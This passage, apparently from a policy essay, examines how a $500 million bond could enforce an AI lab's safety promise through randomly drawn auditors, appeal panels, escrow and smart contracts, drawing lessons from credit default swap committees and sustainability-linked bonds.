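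An auditor's liability can also distort the result. If the auditor wrongly reported a breach, Lab A would lose $500 million and have a strong reason to sue. If the auditor missed a real breach, the public would bear the risk, but perhaps nobody would have a contractual right to compensation. An unsure auditor would therefore find it safer to pass the lab.

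## How could an automated agreement rely on auditors, and what if the verdict is wrong?

An auditor with confidential access could learn more about Lab A's training run than any other outside reporter, but might still be careless, mistaken or bribed. Lab A's agreement could have auditors determine the facts and a program handle the money, with the bond held in escrow until someone has had time to correct a wrong verdict.

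### A combined arrangement

With invented details, the arrangement might work like this:

1. In December 2026 Lab A and the other party sign the resolution rule, and the contract stores a hash of it. They also agree on a list of eight auditors and a list of fifteen people who could hear an appeal. Lab A pays in its $500 million bond.
2. In January 2027 the contract draws an auditor from the list, using a random number that a public service publishes at a set time. The auditor puts up a $5 million bond and receives a fixed fee from a pool that several labs fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.
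3. The auditor follows Lab A's training and releases for the rest of the year. Lab A may correct factual errors in the draft report but has no say over its conclusion.
4. By 15 April 2028 the auditor sends the contract a signed verdict of "breach", "no breach" or "not proven". The message also contains the assurance level and hashes of the rule and the models, but nothing about how Lab A trained them. The full report goes only to Lab A's board, the other party's lawyers and any appeal panel.
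5. Until 30 April anyone may challenge the verdict with a $50,000 deposit, which they get back unless the challenge was frivolous. The contract then draws a three-person appeal panel, and a second auditor to recheck the disputed facts. A verdict of "breach" goes to them even if nobody challenges it.
6. The panel rules by 23 June.
7. On 30 June the contract returns the bond or pays it out as a penalty. Until then nobody can move the money, even if both parties want to.

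Several of these details come from Brundage and colleagues, who would let companies correct factual errors and would reserve full reports for boards and sometimes regulators. They would also treat a finding as out of date once its assumptions no longer hold. If Lab A retrained a model in November, an audit of the October version would not cover the retrained model.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar process for AI agents that take on tasks. The agent puts a bond in escrow, and the client can challenge the work within a set period by posting a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found later affects only the agent's reputation score. If Lab A's agreement required a matching bond, a watchdog would need $500 million to object, so the watchdog's deposit has to be much smaller.

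Parts of this already run as software. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) reports a trial on Base Sepolia, a test network that uses no real money. The contracts held bonds and sent failures to UMA or Kleros for a decision.

The auditor's $5 million bond would discourage carelessness more than bribery. If a false report had a 16% chance of exposure, the bond would deter only bribes below $800,000. If a second team rechecked every audit and caught 80% of false reports, the bond would deter bribes of up to $4 million. Lab A could offer far more, but a much larger bond would exclude small nonprofits like METR. The agreement would therefore still depend on auditors' fear of losing their careers or being prosecuted. Lab A also couldn't know before April 2028 who the second auditor would be, which would make bribery harder.

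### Why one finding is not enough

Suppose that 5% of labs break their promises, and that an audit catches 80% of breaches but wrongly condemns 4% of honest labs. Among 1,000 labs, the auditors would correctly find 40 breaches and wrongly find another 38. A single finding of "breach" would therefore be right only 51% of the time. If the contract took the bond only after several independent auditors had agreed, the results would change as follows:

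| Findings needed | Breaches caught | Honest labs condemned | Chance that the final verdict of "breach" is right | Bond needed to deter a $300 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 4% | 51% | $395 million |
| Two | 64% | 0.16% | 95% | $470 million |
| Three | 51% | 0.006% | 99.8% | $586 million |

Lab A's $500 million bond is large enough if the agreement requires two findings, but too small if it requires three. Requiring two findings instead of one would also cut an honest lab's average loss from $20 million to $800,000.

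These figures assume that the auditors' mistakes are independent. If both read the same doctored logs, the second will probably repeat the first one's error, so the second auditor should start from other evidence, such as chip invoices and cloud bills.

### If no verdict arrives

The agreement also needs a default rule for what happens to the bond if the deadline passes without a verdict. In the contracts that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, one possible default is a refund. That makes sense when a client has paid for a job, because a contractor who delivers nothing should not be paid. But here the refund would go to Lab A, which put up the bond and is also the party under investigation.

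| Default | What Lab A could gain by obstruction | What someone else could gain by blocking the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Return the bond | $500 million after a breach | Little, unless Lab A pays them |
| Take the bond | Nothing | The power to cost an honest lab $500 million, or to demand a ransom |
| Keep the bond locked and draw another auditor | Time, at a cost of about $2 million a month | The power to impose that cost on Lab A |

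Keeping the bond locked is the best of the three at first, because nobody gains much from a short delay. But if the lock could last indefinitely, a guilty lab would pay $25 million a year in financing costs to postpone a $500 million loss, and witnesses would leave or forget in the meantime.

The contract could therefore extend the final date once, to 31 December 2028, and then have the panel decide the easier question of who caused the delay. Emails and visitor records would usually show whether Lab A had admitted the auditor. Lab A would lose the bond if it had refused access or destroyed records, and get it back if the auditor had failed or a third party had interfered. The same rule could apply if the verdict was "not proven" or the panel never ruled.

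Lab A might still disguise obstruction as a cyberattack. To make this harder, Lab A could deposit encrypted copies of its records with a neutral custodian throughout 2027. The auditor could also have several ways to deliver the verdict, so that jamming one would not block it.

### Credit default swaps

Large financial contracts have depended on a panel's findings for years. A credit default swap is an insurance-like contract that pays the buyer if a particular company defaults or suffers another "credit event". Until 2009, buyers had to notify each seller of a credit event, and a seller who disagreed could refuse to pay. Since then, regional Determinations Committees have decided whether a credit event has occurred, and their decisions apply to everyone who uses the standard contract. Their voting members are banks and investment funds. If no answer gets at least 80% of the votes, three outside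 experts decide.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, commissioned an independent review, *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). The review found that the committees had dealt with 142 questions in five years and answered about 57% of them within 30 days. Most people the reviewers consulted thought the decisions were generally right, though many worked for committee members.

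The reviewers saw conflicts of interest as the greatest risk, because the firms that vote often hold swaps themselves. According to the NZ Herald, people at member firms had earlier told reporters that almost every vote involved conflicts and that the rules did not allow anyone to step aside. The law firm Ashurst reports that the industry has since created a separate governance committee whose members must disclose conflicts. In June 2026 the industry also chose an outside company to administer the process.

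A dispute over the packaging company Ardagh shows how the process can go wrong. In 2025 Ardagh's bondholders agreed to exchange debt for control of the company. On 7 October the European committee received the question of whether this was a credit event. Four members voted "yes" and seven "no", according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025), so the question went to outside review. On 3 November the members added a barrister to the list of possible reviewers and, at the same meeting, chose that barrister as one of the three reviewers. The next day they voted seven to four to withdraw the question from review. They later sent it back, and on 15 December the outside panel unanimously sided with the four members who had voted "yes".

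By then, many buyers had sold their positions even though they believed they were right, according to a lawyer for several of them quoted in Bloomberg's *CDS Payout Uncertainty Is Pushing Investors Out of Ardagh Trade* (2025). A second dispute then began over the size of the payout. Arini, a fund that had sold protection, argued that the auction that sets the payout should exclude Ardagh's lower-ranking bonds. Including them would probably cost Arini more, according to The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh* (2026), and rival funds argued for including them. The committee rejected Arini's challenge in January and later set the auction for 11 March 2026, five months after the first question.

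ISDA's *Ardagh credit event processing and trading on new index versions* (2025) shows that the market's systems needed only three days to process the credit event once the panel had ruled. Automating the payment for Lab A's bond would likewise save little time, because most of the delay comes from people deciding what happened. Drawing judges at random could help more, since it would prevent the parties to a dispute from choosing their own.

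The ruling also shows why exceptions need clear wording. One side argued that the bondholders' agreement did not count while any conditions remained, other than formalities. The panel objected in its *Decision* (2025) that the committee had not known which conditions were outstanding and had no clear standard for calling one a formality. An exception for "minor" breaches in Lab A's rule would cause the same problem.

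The committees may use only information that is public or that they can publish. The reviewers for ISDA point out that a credit event can therefore happen without anyone being able to prove it to the committee. They recommend a verdict of "not proven", which would let people return with better evidence. Lab A's panel needs that option too. It also needs confidential access to the auditor's report, because most of the evidence about a training run will never be public.

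Even a correct reading of the rules can produce a result that seems unfair. In 2015 Portugal's central bank in effect wiped out some bondholders of the bank Novo Banco. ISDA's *Novo Banco an exceptional story* (2016) explains that an outside panel found the central bank's action was not a cancellation, conversion or exchange of the bonds, so holders of credit default swaps got no payout for it. The law firm Orrick concluded that committees may follow the exact words of the rules regardless of creditors' losses.

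Lab A's panel would face the same choice if the lab found a loophole. The panel should probably follow the text, interpreted in light of its purpose, because a lab can't plan around a $500 million penalty that depends on what the panel thinks the promise should have covered. The parties could close the loophole in the next agreement.

### Sustainability-linked bonds

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond promises to meet a target, usually for greenhouse gas emissions, and pays investors more interest if it misses. Companies and other borrowers issued 722 of these bonds, worth $273 billion, between 2018 and March 2024, according to *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024).

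The process can be simple when both sides accept the measurement. In July 2026 the supermarket company Tesco announced that it had scored 68% on its emissions measure, above the 60% it needed, so the interest rate on a €750 million bond stayed the same (Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*). Companies that miss their targets do pay, but the sums are small:

| Company | Target | Penalty for missing it |
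|---|---|---|
| General Mills | Cut emissions by 21% between 2020 and 2025 | $1.25 million a year on a $500 million bond |
| Enel | Cut emissions; missed, with penalties from April 2024 | About €25 million across ten bonds, or 0.44% of its interest costs |
| Accor | Two emissions cuts by 2025; missed both | €3.5 million over two years on a €700 million bond |

The figures for General Mills and Enel come from Feldhütter and colleagues, and Accor's from Business Travel News Europe's *Air France-KLM and Accor to pay bond penalties after missing climate goals*. Accor's penalty is 0.5% of the amount it borrowed, while Lab A would lose its whole bond.

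Many of the targets are also easy. Feldhütter and colleagues used companies' past performance to estimate the average chance of missing a target at 14% to 39%, depending on the assumptions. If about a quarter of companies miss, there will be plenty of failures even though most targets are comfortable. Early failures therefore don't disprove the idea that the targets are easy, contrary to the argument in GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good*.

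*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging evidence that, after issuing such a bond, companies reduced their emissions intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that had not issued one. In the paper's theory, the penalty changes behaviour only if it is large enough compared with the cost of meeting the target, which is similar to the deterrence condition for Lab A. Because the penalties are so small, some of the companies were probably already planning to cut emissions and issued the bonds for that reason.

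Lab A could weaken its promise in the same way. If its models usually score 10 out of 100 on the biological-misuse test, a limit of 30 would require no change from the lab, and the bond would be good publicity for a promise it was never likely to break. An outside evaluator should set the limit after seeing how earlier models scored.

The timing of an audit can also delay a penalty. The Italian energy company A2A missed a target, and its higher interest rate was due to start with the first interest period after it published its sustainability report. The auditor's statement was dated 31 March 2025, about two weeks after the annual payment date of 16 March. Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up* reports that the higher rate would start accruing only from the following March, so those two weeks apparently postponed the penalty by a year. Lab A's penalty should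 depend on the date of the breach, regardless of when the auditor signs.

Investors in these bonds earn more when the company fails, and IPE reports that this has put off many responsible investors. Whoever receives Lab A's forfeited bond would stand to gain $500 million from a false verdict. Rival labs, the auditor and the panel should therefore receive none of it beyond any fixed fees. A disaster-relief charity with no part in the agreement would be a better recipient, though any whistleblower bounty would have to come out of the money first.

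The European Commission must report by 21 December 2026 on whether to regulate sustainability-linked bonds, according to *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (de Witte, 2026). Its conclusion may influence how regulators treat other contracts that pay out when a promise is not kept.

### What the law adds

The auditor's verdict would resemble expert determination, in which two parties ask a specialist to settle a technical question and agree to accept the answer. Companies use it to value shares, for example. English courts generally uphold the answer even if the specialist made a mistake, unless there was fraud, the specialist answered the wrong question, or the contract allows a challenge for obvious errors. Expert determination would suit a question such as how many operations a lab used in training.

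Arbitration is better for the appeal, because arbitrators hear both sides on the facts and the meaning of the contract. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, and they can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as an unfair procedure. The parties would have to set the panel up as an arbitration from the start, because if they merely called it a "panel", a court might not treat its ruling as an arbitration award.

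A court can't reverse a payment on a blockchain, but it can order the recipient to return an equal amount. If Lab A got its bond back in June 2028 and a court found in August that the lab had bribed a panel member, the court could order it to pay $500 million and seize its other assets if it refused. This works well against a company with offices and bank accounts but badly against an anonymous account, although courts can sometimes act there too. In December 2019, an English court froze bitcoin that an insurer had paid to hackers as a ransom, after investigators traced it to an exchange.

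British building contracts provide a quick answer but allow for a later correction. Either side can usually take a dispute to an adjudicator, who has 28 days to decide unless the parties extend the time. The loser must comply immediately but can reopen the matter in court or arbitration. Lab A's agreement could do the same by making the panel's ruling final for the program but allowing a court to order repayment if new evidence proved fraud.

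False statements would carry liability beyond the bond, both for Lab A's executives and for an auditor who knowingly signed a false report. To balance the auditor's fear of being sued by Lab A, the agreement could also let the charity that would have received the bond sue the auditor for carelessly missing a breach.

### Does the program still add anything?

If a human panel can overrule the auditor, Lab A's agreement loses much of the appeal of a smart contract, because the parties have to trust the panel and the result is harder to predict. People with money at stake can also lobby or threaten the panel's members, as funds lobbied the Ardagh committee.

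A critic could reasonably ask why the program is needed, since a bank could hold the $500 million under an ordinary escrow agreement and pay it out as the arbitrators direct. The bank would also notice an obvious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, and a programming error could not drain the funds. The swaps market settles large sums through human rulings and conventional contracts.

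This objection is mostly right, because people make the important decisions in either case. An ordinary escrow would also commit the money in advance. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) notes that a smart contract can carry out a decision without separate enforcement proceedings, but only while it controls the assets. A bank that already holds the money can do nearly the same.

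The program's advantage is that nobody can quietly decide not to enforce the agreement. Suppose Lab A asked in June 2028 for another six months, and the other party was an investor in the lab or a government that wanted it to beat a foreign rival. If a bank held the money, both parties could agree to release it. The smart contract would not release it, and everyone could see that the date had not changed. Anyone could also check that the auditors and the panel were drawn at random, whereas Ardagh's committee chose its own reviewers and then withdrew the question.

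These advantages would disappear if the panel could change the dates or reduce the penalty. It should therefore only be able to confirm a breach, reject it, or find that the evidence doesn't prove one, and it should have to do so by a fixed date. Labs that distrust smart contracts could leave the money in a bank and use a program only for the draws and the public record of deadlines. This would keep much of the benefit without the risk of losing $500 million to a programming error, but the labs would again depend on the bank and the other party to enforce the agreement.

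### Penalties other than money

A lab racing for a lead worth $100 billion may not be deterred by a $500 million bond. Losing computing power would hurt it more, because it could not train its next model. Cloud companies could agree in advance to suspend Lab A's account after a breach, and chips with built-in guarantees might one day enforce a suspension themselves.

A mistaken suspension could do much more damage than a mistaken fine. A court can order someone to repay $500 million, but it cannot give a hospital back the month in which its software did not work. The proof required should therefore depend on how much harm the penalty would do if the verdict were wrong. Let $W$ be that harm and $M$ the harm that the penalty would prevent if the breach were real. Imposing it does more good than harm on average if the probability of a breach, $P$, satisfies

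$$P > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

Suppose again that an untested release does an average of $1 billion in harm. If each of these penalties would prevent all of it, the required probabilities would be:

| Penalty | Harm if the verdict is wrong | Probability of a breach needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model for two weeks while the evaluator tests it | $50 million | 5% |
| Suspend all of the lab's computing for a month | $3 billion | 75% |
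| Delete the model permanently | $19 billion | 95% |

One auditor's finding has a 51% chance of being right, which would justify withdrawing the model but not suspending all the lab's computing. Two independent findings would just reach the 95% threshold for deletion. But withdrawing the model already prevents most of the harm, so deleting it as well would prevent little more and would need much stronger proof than the table suggests. If both auditors had relied on the same forged log, both findings could be wrong, and nobody could restore the model after it was deleted.

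A program that could switch off Lab A's chips would also attract attackers. A rival or a hostile government might pay far more than $500 million to stop the lab's work for a month, and one false report would be enough to do it. The program should therefore impose only short, reversible penalties by itself. It could withdraw the model for two weeks as soon as the first auditor reported a breach, then restore it automatically unless the panel voted to extend the withdrawal. Suspending the rest of the lab's computing should require two findings and an order from a court or regulator, which could first make sure that hospitals and other essential customers had another provider.
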